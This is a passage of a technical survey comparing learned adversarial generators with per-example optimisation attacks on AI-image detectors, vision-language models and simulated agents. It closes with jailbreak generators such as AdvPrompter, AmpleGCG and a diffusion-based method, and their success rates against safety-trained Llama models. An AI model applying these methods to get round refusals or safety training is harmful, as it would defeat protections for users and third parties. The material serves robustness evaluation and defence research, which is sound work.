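When the detector's gradients are slow to compute, g/c is small and the break-even point approaches M/k. When they are fast to compute, Tricker's own computation takes up most of the training time, and replacing the optimisation attack saves little time. Training Tricker took only about 1.7 times as long per picture against D³ as against GramNet, while MIG took 43 times as long.

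The break-even point also depends on how computation is measured. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count forward and backward passes through the target network, as AttackBench does. By that measure, and with MIG's original 500 gradients per image, Tricker would break even after about 260 images on D³ and 130 on GramNet. By running time, D³ needs fewer images than GramNet. The order reverses because the count leaves out the passes through Tricker itself.

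Gradients take even more computation when an attack uses several large surrogates. Shahgir and colleagues estimate that training SPARK takes as much computation as 230,000 ordinary attacks with three surrogates, but only 14,700 with five.

### Similar success, different perturbations

When each attack had access to the detector's gradients, average recall fell to 0.71% under Tricker, 1.56% under MIG and 0.35% under MuMoDIG. One of the 20 pairings, GramNet with pictures from an image model called VAR, raised MIG's average considerably because recall there was 17.6%. Without it, MIG's average would be about 0.72%, almost the same as Tricker's.

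Plain PGD with the same budget reduced average recall to 2.9%. Recall fell to zero on every detector except RINE, so the more elaborate attacks were unnecessary on the other three. Awad and colleagues don't report PGD's running time. If it took a tenth as long as MIG on D³, Tricker's break-even point there would rise from 608 images to about 6,100.

The perturbations differed much more than the success rates. The table gives their average RMSE in brightness levels:

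| Detector | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 6.80 | 9.91 | 9.82 |
| GramNet | 6.38 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| RINE | 3.61 | 10.22 | 9.89 |
| SPAI | 6.16 | 6.91 | 1.71 |

Tricker made the smallest perturbations on D³ and RINE, but on GramNet its perturbations were more than three times as large as MIG's and four times as large as MuMoDIG's. Despite these differences, Tricker and MuMoDIG have the same average perturbation size across the four detectors, 5.74.

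RMSE also doesn't measure the largest change, which the budget of 16 levels limits for MIG and MuMoDIG but not for Tricker. An RMSE of 5.74 could mean that every value changed by 5.74 levels, or that 1% of the values changed by 57.4 and the rest stayed the same. In Tricker's worst examples, Awad and colleagues found ring-like patterns and small areas that were too bright, while MIG and MuMoDIG tended to spread noise over the whole picture.

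### A fixed budget does not measure the minimal norm

MIG and MuMoDIG may use their whole perturbation budget even when a much smaller perturbation would be enough. In the linear example with two inputs, the minimal perturbation ε* is 0.1. If a signed attack with a budget of 0.2 completes all its steps, it ends with a perturbation of 0.2, twice the minimum. MIG's published algorithm also runs for a set number of steps without checking whether it has already succeeded.

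MIG's RMSE of 10.22 on RINE therefore doesn't show that an optimisation attack needs such large perturbations, and Tricker's 3.61 is evidence that smaller ones usually suffice. On GramNet, however, MuMoDIG nearly always succeeded with much smaller perturbations than Tricker's. Awad and colleagues don't explain why MIG and MuMoDIG stayed so far below their budget there. The attacks' steps may have cancelled out, or the gradients may have vanished once the detector was confident that the picture was real.

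A fair comparison of speed would give every attack the same problem. If MIG stopped at its first success, it would save time and make smaller perturbations. If it had to find the smallest budget that works, it would take longer. Starting from a success at 16 levels, five more runs would locate that budget to within half a level. On D³, all six runs would take about 95 seconds, which would lower Tricker's break-even point to about 100 images. But the two attacks would then be solving different problems, because Tricker has no budget to adjust and does not search for the smallest perturbation.

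Cinà and colleagues found that searching over budgets can be slow. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD, a fixed-budget attack, took 1,086 seconds and reached an optimality of 98%. PDPGD, which minimises the norm directly, took 339 seconds and reached 97.3%. Cinà and colleagues attribute APGD's slowness partly to this search and partly to its original code.

Another solution is to match the perturbation sizes the attacks actually use. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) compared ordinary ℓ1 attacks with versions that also capped the change to any one value. Each time a capped attack succeeded, they measured the perturbation's ℓ1 norm and reran the ordinary attack with that norm as its budget. Someone could test Tricker similarly by measuring the ℓ2 norm of its perturbation on each picture and giving an ℓ2 attack the same budget. Awad and colleagues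 did not run such a test.

Even a matched comparison at one perturbation size might not hold at others. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in an ℓ2 robustness ranking when the perturbation size changed from its usual value.

### Compressed pictures and unfamiliar detectors

Online platforms often compress or resize pictures, so Awad and colleagues also measured recall after four such changes. Here each attack had access to the detector on which they tested it:

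| Change to the picture | No attack | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 55.07% | 32.15% | 0.46% | 2.78% |
| Blurring | 86.08% | 59.24% | 25.37% | 37.09% |
| Half the resolution | 81.09% | 24.67% | 2.70% | 1.46% |
| Double the resolution | 89.42% | 13.91% | 1.60% | 0.44% |

Tricker did much worse than the other two attacks in every row. The JPEG averages understate the gap because compression alone reduced GramNet's recall from 93.54% to 0.48%, so an attack could barely lower it further. On the other three detectors, average recall after compression was about 43% with Tricker and 0.6% with MIG.

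However, the changes to the pictures only partly explain Tricker's higher recall in this table. Its figures average over every combination of training and test image models, so four fifths of them involve pictures from a model Tricker was not trained on, whereas the earlier figure of 0.71% involved only familiar models. The attack could fail on unfamiliar pictures even without compression. On D³, Trickers trained on other image models left a recall of 42.58% on BigGAN pictures, although most other combinations transferred better.

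Perturbation size doesn't fully explain the results after compression, although larger perturbations might survive it better. On SPAI, MuMoDIG's perturbations were much smaller than Tricker's, yet they left recall at 10.81% after compression, compared with 37.89% for Tricker.

Tricker was also the weakest of the three attacks against detectors they had no access to. The detectors' average recall was 67.96% under Tricker, 51.1% under MuMoDIG and 45.8% under MIG. The result depended heavily on the surrogate detector used for training. Trickers trained against RINE reduced GramNet's recall to 6.20% on images from unfamiliar models, but those trained against GramNet left RINE's recall at 96.36%, no lower than without an attack.

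### What the formula leaves out

The break-even formula counts all attempts, whether or not they succeed. This makes little difference in the main white-box test, where almost every attempt succeeded. If more attempts failed, an evaluator could follow Amos's suggestion and pass the failed images to a conventional solver. If a fraction f of the images needed this second attack, the saving per image would fall to (1 − f)t_A − t_T. For D³ with unfamiliar BigGAN images, taking f as 0.426 raises the break-even point against MIG from 608 images to about 1,060.

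The formula also covers only one training run. A tester has to make up for the training time again for each new detector, each new version of a detector, and any image model that an existing Tricker doesn't transfer well to.

Tuning Tricker with five full trial runs on RINE before the final one would raise the break-even point against MIG from 1,296 images to 7,773, although the chosen settings might then work for other detectors too. Stopping training after the third epoch would instead lower it to about 89 images, but the perturbations would be larger. By that epoch, Tricker had reached nearly 99% success on RINE with BigGAN pictures, and the remaining training mainly made the altered pictures closer to the originals.

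MIG's speed also depends on its settings. In their *Supplementary Material for Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers* (2023), Ma and colleagues processed the 20 points on each line together, which took only three times as long as processing one. Using six points took about as long as one and lowered the average success rate, mostly on unfamiliar networks, by 1.9 percentage points. A similar threefold speed-up on D³ would raise Tricker's break-even point there to about 1,800 images.

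## SPARK: a learned guess as the starting point for optimisation

Tricker cannot itself improve a perturbation that fails. SPARK, the generator of Shahgir and colleagues, produces perturbations that an ordinary gradient attack can refine. SPARK attacks vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and reply in text. The attacker has a source picture, such as one of a dog, and a target picture, such as one of a boat, and tries to alter the dog picture so that the model describes it as a boat.

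The attacker has no access to the model under attack, called the victim, so this is a transfer attack. The surrogates are image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. With s for the source picture, t for the target picture and E₁, E₂ and so on for the encoders, the attacker looks for

the δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε that maximises the average similarity of Eᵢ(s + δ) and Eᵢ(t).

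A high similarity doesn't guarantee success, because the victim may process the picture differently from the surrogates.

### The attacks that SPARK starts

Shahgir and colleagues used SPARK to start three gradient attacks, each of which normally takes 300 steps per pair of pictures:

- M-Attack-V2 comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. An earlier attack, M-Attack, compared one random crop of each picture per step. Zhao and colleagues found that its gradients in consecutive steps were almost unrelated, even where the crops overlapped. Their version averages the gradients of ten crops and adds two pictures that resemble the target.
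- MPCAttack comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. It joins the outputs of encoders trained in three different ways, and its loss moves the altered picture towards the target and away from the source.
- PRAFAttack comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. It also compares the encoders' intermediate layers, patch by patch, and uses only the 60% of patches that match best. The target picture is coarse at first (56 × 56 pixels) and becomes sharper in two stages. On their hardware, one attack took 109 seconds.

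In the comparisons below, these attacks start from either SPARK's output or random noise. The published PRAFAttack and M-Attack-V2 algorithms start instead from the unaltered picture, which contains no more information about the target than noise does.

### Four passes through one network

SPARK begins with random noise and passes it through the same network, G, four times. Each pass computes

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + G(s, z, tanh(hₖ), k)

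δₖ₊₁ = ε · tanh(hₖ₊₁).

Here z contains the surrogates' outputs for the target picture, k is the pass number, and h holds one unrestricted number for each colour value. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the perturbation δ always stays within the budget.

For example, a single colour value with a budget of 16 levels and a random start of +8 levels has h = 0.55. If G outputs −1 in each of the next three passes, h becomes −0.45, −1.45 and −2.45, giving perturbations of −6.8, −14.3 and −15.8 levels. The first pass moves the value by almost 15 levels, whereas GENADA, the repeated generator for time series, can move a value by only a fixed fraction of the budget per pass.

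The tanh also helps with training because its slope becomes small near the edge of the budget but never reaches zero, unlike the slope of the projection, which Yang and colleagues had to ignore when they trained their learned update rule.

Their rule received a new gradient at every step, but SPARK receives none and doesn't run the surrogates again after encoding the target picture. Its four passes therefore take little computation, but G has only the pictures and the current perturbation from which to predict what still needs to change.

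### A loss after every pass

Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK to minimise the average loss over all four passes:

¼ · [L(s + δ₁, t) + L(s + δ₂, t) + L(s + δ₃, t) + L(s + δ₄, t)]

SPARK adapts its loss, L, from PRAFAttack. The loss rewards similarity between the encoders' final outputs and penalises differences in the selected intermediate layers. SPARK randomly crops each altered picture before calculating the loss.

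The loss includes every pass because each should produce a working perturbation, not merely prepare for the next one. All passes share the same parameters, so a loss on the last pass alone would guide the earlier ones only indirectly. The loss weights the four passes equally, whereas AdvGNN's training gives more weight to the early steps.

Training on the final pass alone, rather than with the full loss, lowered the success rate from 53.4% to 52.2% with four passes and from 54.9% to 52.5% with six. The two extra passes added 1.5 percentage points with the full loss but only 0.3 when training used the final pass alone. On unfamiliar classes, they made the version trained on the final pass slightly worse. The choice of L mattered more, as success fell to 41.6% when Shahgir and colleagues replaced it with a contrastive loss like MPCAttack's.

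The training set contained 50,400 pairs of pictures from 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each source class had one fixed target class, so a given breed of dog might always be paired with a boat. The main test used 1,000 pairs of new pictures with the same class pairings, so it measures how well SPARK applies learned transformations to new pictures.

### What the learned start adds

The surrogates were DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures alone, and two versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The victims were six open vision-language models, including Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Starting from SPARK raised PRAFAttack's average success rate across the six victims after 300 steps from 61.6% to 69.0%, MPCAttack's from 48.5% to 59.9%, and M-Attack-V2's from 50.5% to 65.8%.

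PRAFAttack needed far fewer steps from the learned start. It reached a success rate of 63.4% after 50 steps, compared with 61.6% after 300 steps from noise. SPARK's perturbations had a success rate of 53.4% before any gradient steps. The first 50 steps added 10 percentage points, the next 250 added 5.6, and another 300 added only 1.2.

At 600 steps, PRAFAttack reached 70.2% from SPARK and 66.8% from noise, so the gap had shrunk from 7.4 points to 3.4. When Shahgir and colleagues combined this test with two others, for a total of 3,000 pairs, the remaining improvement was statistically significant on four of the six victims. Longer runs might narrow the gap further. Even so, 300 steps from SPARK did better than 600 from noise, so the learned start improved the attack more than doubling the number of steps did.

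The larger improvements for MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 may have a different cause. SPARK was trained with PRAFAttack's loss, which seems to suit these victim models better, and its output alone beat both attacks. Starting them from SPARK's output therefore gives them the benefit of a better objective as well as a head start. Shahgir and colleagues did not report running MPCAttack from a perturbation made by PRAFAttack, a test that would separate the two effects. PRAFAttack's own gain of 7.4 points is the cleaner measure of what learning adds.

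Better gradients can also reduce the number of steps needed, without any learning. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack-V2 did better in 100 steps than M-Attack did in 500 on all six commercial models they tested, although each M-Attack-V2 step takes more computation.

### Five surrogates and commercial models

A stronger version of PRAFAttack uses five encoders, including a larger CLIP model and the encoder of a small vision-language model. Shahgir and colleagues started this version from the output of the same SPARK generator, which they had trained with three encoders and did not retrain. Average success on the six open models rose from 72.6% to 76.2%.

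They also attacked three commercial models:

| Victim | PRAFAttack from noise | PRAFAttack from SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 50.7% |

The average improvement was 4.4 points on familiar classes and 6.0 on unfamiliar ones. The learned start therefore still helps when the surrogates change, although the improvement on the open models was only half as large as with the original three encoders. Success depended much more on the victim model than on the start. From either start, PRAFAttack succeeded about twice as often on Claude Opus 5.5 as on GPT-6.1 Sol.

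### The generator on its own

Without any gradient steps, SPARK succeeded on 53.4% of the familiar pairs. It beat MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2, and used about 1/150 as much computation as MPCAttack or PRAFAttack.

Shahgir and colleagues also tested 1,000 pairs from the 200 ImageNet classes that they had left out of training, and 1,000 from ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs, again without any of the training classes. The percentages in brackets show how much of its success on familiar classes each attack kept:

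| Attack | Familiar classes | Unseen classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK alone | 53.4% | 40.8% (76%) | 19.9% (37%) |
| PRAFAttack from noise | 61.6% | 58.8% (95%) | 43.0% (70%) |
| PRAFAttack from SPARK | 69.0% | 66.6% (97%) | 52.0% (75%) |

When PRAFAttack starts from noise, it uses nothing learned from earlier pairs, so the drop in its success indicates how much harder the new pictures are. On unseen classes its success fell by only a twentieth, while SPARK's success without PRAFAttack fell by a quarter, so most of SPARK's drop must come from the unfamiliar classes or pairings. ObjectNet is harder for both attacks, but SPARK's success fell more sharply. It was 87% of PRAFAttack's on familiar classes and 46% of PRAFAttack's on ObjectNet.

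The combination kept the largest share of its success in both tests. SPARK's start added 7.4 points on familiar classes, 7.8 on unseen classes and 9.0 on ObjectNet, even though SPARK alone failed on four fifths of the ObjectNet pairs. A failed perturbation can still be much closer to a successful one than noise is, and the gradient steps then correct it, which a generator alone can't do.

### Why AnyAttack did so much worse

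SPARK's results look very different from those of AnyAttack, a one-pass generator that Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained on LAION-400M, a huge collection of web pictures. On the familiar pairs, AnyAttack succeeded 0.4% of the time. In Li and colleagues' tests, its average targeted success rate was about 1% on open models and 0.6% on commercial ones.

A single-pass version of SPARK succeeded on 42.2% of the same pairs, so using only one pass doesn't explain these failures. A more likely reason is that AnyAttack doesn't take the source picture as input. It turns the encoded target picture into a pattern that has to work on any source, whereas SPARK can fit its perturbation to the picture it alters. The two generators also differ in training data, losses and surrogates, and a single pass of SPARK takes about 12 times as much computation as AnyAttack. No experiment has tested these differences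 one at a time.

### Halving the budget

All the results so far used a budget of 16/255. When Shahgir and colleagues reduced it to 8/255, they first tried to reuse the existing generator. Halving its perturbations gave a success rate of 2.6%, clipping every value to the new limit gave 3.8%, and clipping after every pass gave 5.3%.

They then trained a new generator at 8/255 with the same design and settings:

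| Attack at 8/255 | Familiar classes | Unseen classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old generator, clipped after every pass | 5.3% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| New generator | 22.1% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| PRAFAttack from noise, 300 steps | 22.5% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| PRAFAttack from new generator, 300 steps | 25.4% | 22.6% | 22.0% |

These results count against the idea that small budgets defeat learned attackers, because the generator lost a smaller share of its success than the gradient attack did when the budget shrank. On familiar classes, the new generator kept 41% of SPARK's success at 16/255, while PRAFAttack kept 37% of its own, and the difference between them fell from 8.2 points to 0.4. The old generator failed because it was trained for a different budget. It's less clear whether this failure is specific to learned perturbations, because Shahgir and colleagues did not try shrinking PRAFAttack's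 perturbations in the same way.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues may not be good evidence for the rule. On GPT-6 Astra, AnyAttack's success fell from 28% at 16/255 to 3% at 8/255 and 0% at 4/255, while M-Attack-V2's fell much less sharply, from 68% to 44% and 13%. But if AnyAttack's generator was trained only for the largest budget, SPARK's results suggest that its success would collapse at smaller budgets even if a generator trained for 8/255 could succeed.

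The test at 8/255 does not settle the narrower claim of Jaeckle and Kumar, whose test cases had budgets barely large enough for PGD to succeed. This test used the same budget for every pair, and nobody knows how far it was above the minimum. Extra precision also probably helps less in a transfer attack, because getting slightly closer to the best perturbation for the surrogates may not bring the optimiser any closer to the best one for the victim.

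### Looping or widening the network

SPARK's four passes take about 2.3 times as much computation as a single one, including the work of encoding the target. Shahgir and colleagues tested whether a bigger one-pass generator would use that computation equally well:

| Generator | Parameters | Computation (billion operations) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 9.8 million | 161 | 42.2% |
| One pass, twice as wide | 35.5 million | 367 | 43.7% |
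| Four passes, shared parameters | 9.8 million | 373 | 53.4% |
| Four passes, separate parameters | 39.1 million | 373 | 50.8% |

Doubling the width added 1.5 points, while looping added 11.2 for about the same computation. The wider network gained almost nothing on unseen classes. This is evidence that the one-pass version was limited more by a lack of opportunities to revise its answer than by its capacity.

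The version with separate parameters for each pass, which had four times as many parameters, reached a lower loss on both the training and validation pairs but succeeded less often. It probably used the extra parameters to learn details specific to the surrogates, which determine the loss, that don't help against the victims, which determine success.

Running the generator repeatedly also has limits. When Shahgir and colleagues ran the four-pass generator for 16 passes, its success rate rose by only about one point, and 24 passes did no better. By contrast, PRAFAttack, which computes a new gradient at each step, gained 5.2 points between steps 300 and 600.

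### Success as a language model judges it

A vision-language model outputs a description instead of a class, so there is no margin whose sign shows whether an attack succeeded. In these tests, the victim model described the altered picture and the target picture in at most 20 words each. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, acted as judge and rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Shahgir and colleagues counted a rating of at least 0.5 as a success. The judge's instructions defined ratings between 0.5 and 0.7 as descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details.

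The judge and the threshold both affect the results. GPT-6.1 Terra's scores for the same descriptions were 0.116 higher on average than Qwen's. For PRAFAttack with five surrogates, this raised the success rate on familiar classes from 72.6% to 82.4%, a bigger change than SPARK made. The learned start still did better under both judges, by 3.7 points with Qwen and 2.9 with GPT-6.1 Terra. In tests by Wang and colleagues, PRAFAttack's success rate on an older model, GPT-4o, was 92.5% with a threshold of 0.5, 73.7% with 0.7 and 20.6% with 0.9.

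Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and a different judge, which may partly explain why AnyAttack reached 28% on GPT-6 Astra in their test. The ranking of the attacks also differs between papers. MPCAttack beat M-Attack-V2 on all 12 models that Wang and colleagues tested, but lost to it by 24 to 32 points on the three GPT-6 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, where both attacks used the same surrogates.

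When every attack fails on a pair, these tests also can't show whether the attacks missed an adversarial example or none exists within the budget. At 8/255, the best combination reached a success rate of 26.8% after 600 steps. White-box attacks could reduce this uncertainty for the six open models, whose weights are public. Without such a test, an attack with a 22% success rate could be finding most of the adversarial examples that exist or only a small fraction of them.

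### The cost of the learned start

Training took 13.1 × 10¹⁸ operations and went through the 50,400 pairs about 160 times. With five surrogates, 100 steps from SPARK were about as successful as 300 from noise, so Shahgir and colleagues calculate that it takes about 22,000 pairs to save as much computation as training used. With three surrogates, each gradient step takes much less computation, so skipping steps saves less. Even if 50 steps replace 300, the same formula gives about 280,000 pairs.

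Numbers like these are realistic for one use Shahgir and colleagues have in mind, altering large collections of pictures so that automated scrapers misread them. SPARK would not save computation in a test on 1,000 pairs, so the reason to use it there would be its higher success rate. The old generator's failure at 8/255 suggests that a substantially smaller budget requires another round of training.

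### Learned starts in adversarial training

Five years earlier, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, used a learned start for a different purpose. They wanted to train robust classifiers with FGSM, which is much faster than PGD but can produce classifiers with no real robustness. Their small generator, g, reads the picture and the sign of the classifier's gradient and outputs a starting perturbation η. One signed step follows:

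δ = Π( η + α · sign(∇J(x + η)) )

They trained the generator and the classifier against each other, updating the generator once for every 20 classifier updates. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier's best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.5%, compared with 48.7% after training with ten-step PGD. Training took 83 minutes instead of 265. Training with FGSM from random starts took 51 minutes and reached 37.1% at its best, but the classifier's robustness had fallen to zero by the end.

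The generator needed the gradient as input. When it received only the image, robust accuracy fell to zero by the end of training, much as it did with the image-only attacker of Jiang and colleagues. SPARK works without gradients, but its task is easier in one respect, because its surrogates stay fixed while it learns. In adversarial training, the classifier keeps changing as it learns to resist the generator's attacks.

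Part of the improvement came from comparing learned starts with a poorly tuned random start. With a different learning-rate schedule, Jia and colleagues found that random starts reached 42.9% in 15 minutes without collapsing, while learned starts reached 46.2% in 23 minutes. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) later returned to random starts, arguing that a suitable step size gives comparable robustness with less training time. SPARK has not yet been tested against a similarly improved start that needs no training, such as a few gradient steps on a single small surrogate.

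## Learned search for rare failures in agents and language models

The attacks described so far start from a given picture and look for a change that fools the network. Someone testing a self-driving car instead has to search for the few roads where it may crash, even if it handles nearly all others safely. Such failures are "hard to find" because they are rare across the population of inputs, which is one of the term's four meanings. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to help find them.

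They tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid body that starts in a random standing pose, and fails if the body falls. The tester may choose the track or the pose, but only from those the agent would normally encounter, so there is no perturbation and no budget. Each run ends in success or failure, with no margin to show how close the agent came to failing.

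### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A typical fully trained humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 runs. Even 300,000 test runs, more than its whole training took, would produce only about three failures. That is far too few for the tester to train a network to predict, from the starting situation x, how likely the agent is to fail.

Uesato and colleagues instead used records from the agent's training, when it had failed much more often. Their predictor estimated the risk of failure from the situation x and a description θ of the agent at that point, such as how long it had trained. To test the final agent, they drew many ordinary situations, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. Scoring a situation took far less time than running the agent.

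A simple case shows why failures of earlier agents can help find failures of the final one. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) · h(θ), where g measures how dangerous situation x is and h measures how weak agent θ is. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it supplies 1,000 times as many examples for learning g. Even a large error in the predictor's estimate of h for the final agent doesn't affect the search, because h multiplies every situation's score equally and so doesn't change their order.

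The method depends on earlier agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If an early humanoid falls from crouching poses and the final one only from twisted poses, the predictor will select the wrong poses to test.

### From 100,000 runs to 100

When one run in 100,000 fails, random testing needs 100,000 runs on average to find a failure, and about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A predictor that raises the hit rate a thousandfold reduces these numbers to 100 and about 300.

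Uesato and colleagues measured improvements of this size. The table gives medians over five agents for each task:

| Task | Runs to a failure, random testing | Runs to a failure, with predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The expected search time fell from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes on the driving task, and from 77 hours to 6 minutes on the humanoid task. Including the 5 and 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the searches were 27 and 61 times faster. Finding a single failure therefore saved more time than the training took, whereas Tricker needed at least 608 images to make up its training time. But Uesato and colleagues already had the training records. If they had needed 300,000 new humanoid runs to train the predictor, random testing would usually have found a failure sooner.

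The records were useful even without a learned predictor. On the humanoid task, rerunning the situations that had caused failures in training found a new failure after a median of 10,000 runs. Random testing needed 11 times as many runs, while the predictor needed about 1/300 as many. For one of the five agents, none of the old situations caused a failure. The predictor could also recognise dangerous poses that the agent had not met before.

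Learning helped more on the humanoid task, where failures were rarer. Random testing takes proportionally longer as failures become rarer, but the predictor's training examples come from weaker agents, so they don't become scarcer as the final agent improves. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

### Estimating the failure rate

Finding one failure doesn't show how often the agent fails. If the tester deliberately picks dangerous situations, the share of failed runs will be too high. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each run a weight:

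estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the normal probability of situation x, and Q(x) is the probability that the tester picks it.

Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the agent fails in 1% of runs that start in a dangerous situation and never in other runs. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who picks only dangerous situations will see about ten failures in 1,000 runs. These situations come up 1,000 times as often in the test as they normally would, so each failure is given a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate is then 10 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

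If there is a second danger, just as common and risky as the first, that the predictor fails to recognise, the true failure rate doubles. If the tester picks this second kind of situation only once in a million runs, a test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If the test does include one and the agent fails, that single failure has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 1, as though the agent always failed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

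Uesato and colleagues reduce the risk by sampling situations in proportion to P(x) · √f(x), where f is the predicted probability of failure. With a perfect predictor, this gives the estimate with the lowest variance. Because of the square root, 100 times the predicted risk raises a situation's sampling weight only tenfold, so the tester still tries situations with lower predicted risk. They also suggest running random testing alongside, which at worst doubles the work.

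The estimator needed 750 driving runs instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. The 34-fold reduction for the humanoid is much smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction in the search for a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

### Why perturbation norms do not carry over to text

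In tests of language models, the rare event is usually a harmful answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it has been trained to refuse. As with images, the attacker can search for one prompt at a time or train a generator to produce them, but can't use the same norms to measure the result.

A colour value in an image can change by as little as one level out of 255, but text has no equivalent small step. It consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the numbers a computer assigns to them are arbitrary labels, so neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words. An evaluator can count the changed words, as Bose and colleagues did when they limited changes to 15% of a film review. However, this count is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it while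 replacing every word.

A jailbreak also has no obvious counterpart to the minimal perturbation ε*, because it only has to keep the purpose of the request and need not stay close to any original text. Whether it has succeeded is also a matter of judgement. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that most evaluations use a language model as judge, and that such judges are often only slightly better than random guessing. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older ones. Uesato and colleagues avoided the difficulty of judging success because a simulator can detect whether a car has hit a wall.

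Some researchers report perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) reports an average perplexity of 12 for the text its generator adds to prompts aimed at one model, Vicuna-7B, compared with about 92,000 for GCG, a per-prompt search that tends to produce gibberish. Perplexity shows how natural a prompt looks, which matters if a filter rejects gibberish, but it doesn't measure how far the prompt is from the original.

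### Trained generators against per-prompt search

AdvPrompter is a language model that reads a request and writes a short addition to it. Its training alternates between searching for additions that work better than its current ones and learning to produce them. Training took about 16 hours on two graphics processors for target models with 7 billion parameters. The trained model then took one or two seconds per prompt, while GCG and AutoDAN, which run a new search for each prompt, took more than 20 minutes. On equal hardware, the time saved would exceed the training time after fewer than 50 prompts.

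The success rates depended heavily on the target. In the table, each generator had ten attempts at each new request, and GCG ran one search for each request in the training set:

| Target | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, first trained on Vicuna-13B | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5% | 85.6% | 99.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 95.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.7% | 46.1% | 23.7% |

Llama 2 was by far the most resistant of these targets, and the ordinary generator did badly against it. Training the generator first against the weaker Vicuna-13B raised its success rate on Llama 2 sixfold. As with the humanoid, a system that failed more often supplied examples that were rare in the more robust one. The generator trained this way also beat GCG, but only when allowed repeated attempts, and its success rate with one attempt was 12.5%. Paulus and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the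 response contained no refusal phrases, and a stricter judge lowered the rates of all the methods.

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) learns from successful prompts that GCG tries during its search but does not select. On 100 test requests to Llama 2, it produced 200 candidates per request in a total of six minutes and succeeded on 99% of requests. GCG, which searches separately for each request, took 122 hours. It succeeded on 1% of requests with its final choices and on 16% when Liao and Sun tested every candidate it had tried.

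The test set exaggerates this difference. Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 requests because GCG had failed on them when it searched separately for each request, so GCG's separate searches were bound to score zero on those 56, much as PGD was on the hard instances for BaB-Attack. A fairer comparison is with a set of 257 additions that GCG had optimised for many requests at once. These took six hours to find and succeeded on 94% of the test requests, including 80% of the 56. Most of the improvement therefore came from sharing information between requests, which doesn't require a trained generator.

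AmpleGCG's six minutes also exclude the time spent on the searches that produced its training data. At GCG's rate in the test, those searches, which covered 445 requests, would take about 540 hours. When Liao and Sun trained AmpleGCG on four open models and tried it on GPT-4, a more resistant model, it succeeded on only 6% to 12% of requests, although additions that GCG had optimised jointly on the same four models succeeded on at most 2%.

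### A comparison on models trained to resist

A later generator did much better on resistant targets. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses an existing language model that has learned prompts and responses together, and can therefore propose prompts likely to lead to a given kind of response. It needs no training against the target. The comparison covered 100 harmful requests and several versions of Llama 3 8B, three of them with extra training against attacks:

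| Target | Diffusion generator | GCG | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| With latent adversarial training | 98% | 20% | 6% |
| With circuit breakers | 100% | 8% | 77% |
| With MixAT | 88% | 1% | 2% |

Best-of-N, which randomly changes the characters of a request without learning, matched the generator on the ordinary model but did worse on the resistant ones. GCG fell furthest behind on the resistant models, even though it optimised its prompts against each target. These results are evidence against a general rule that trained generators fail where attacks are hard to find.

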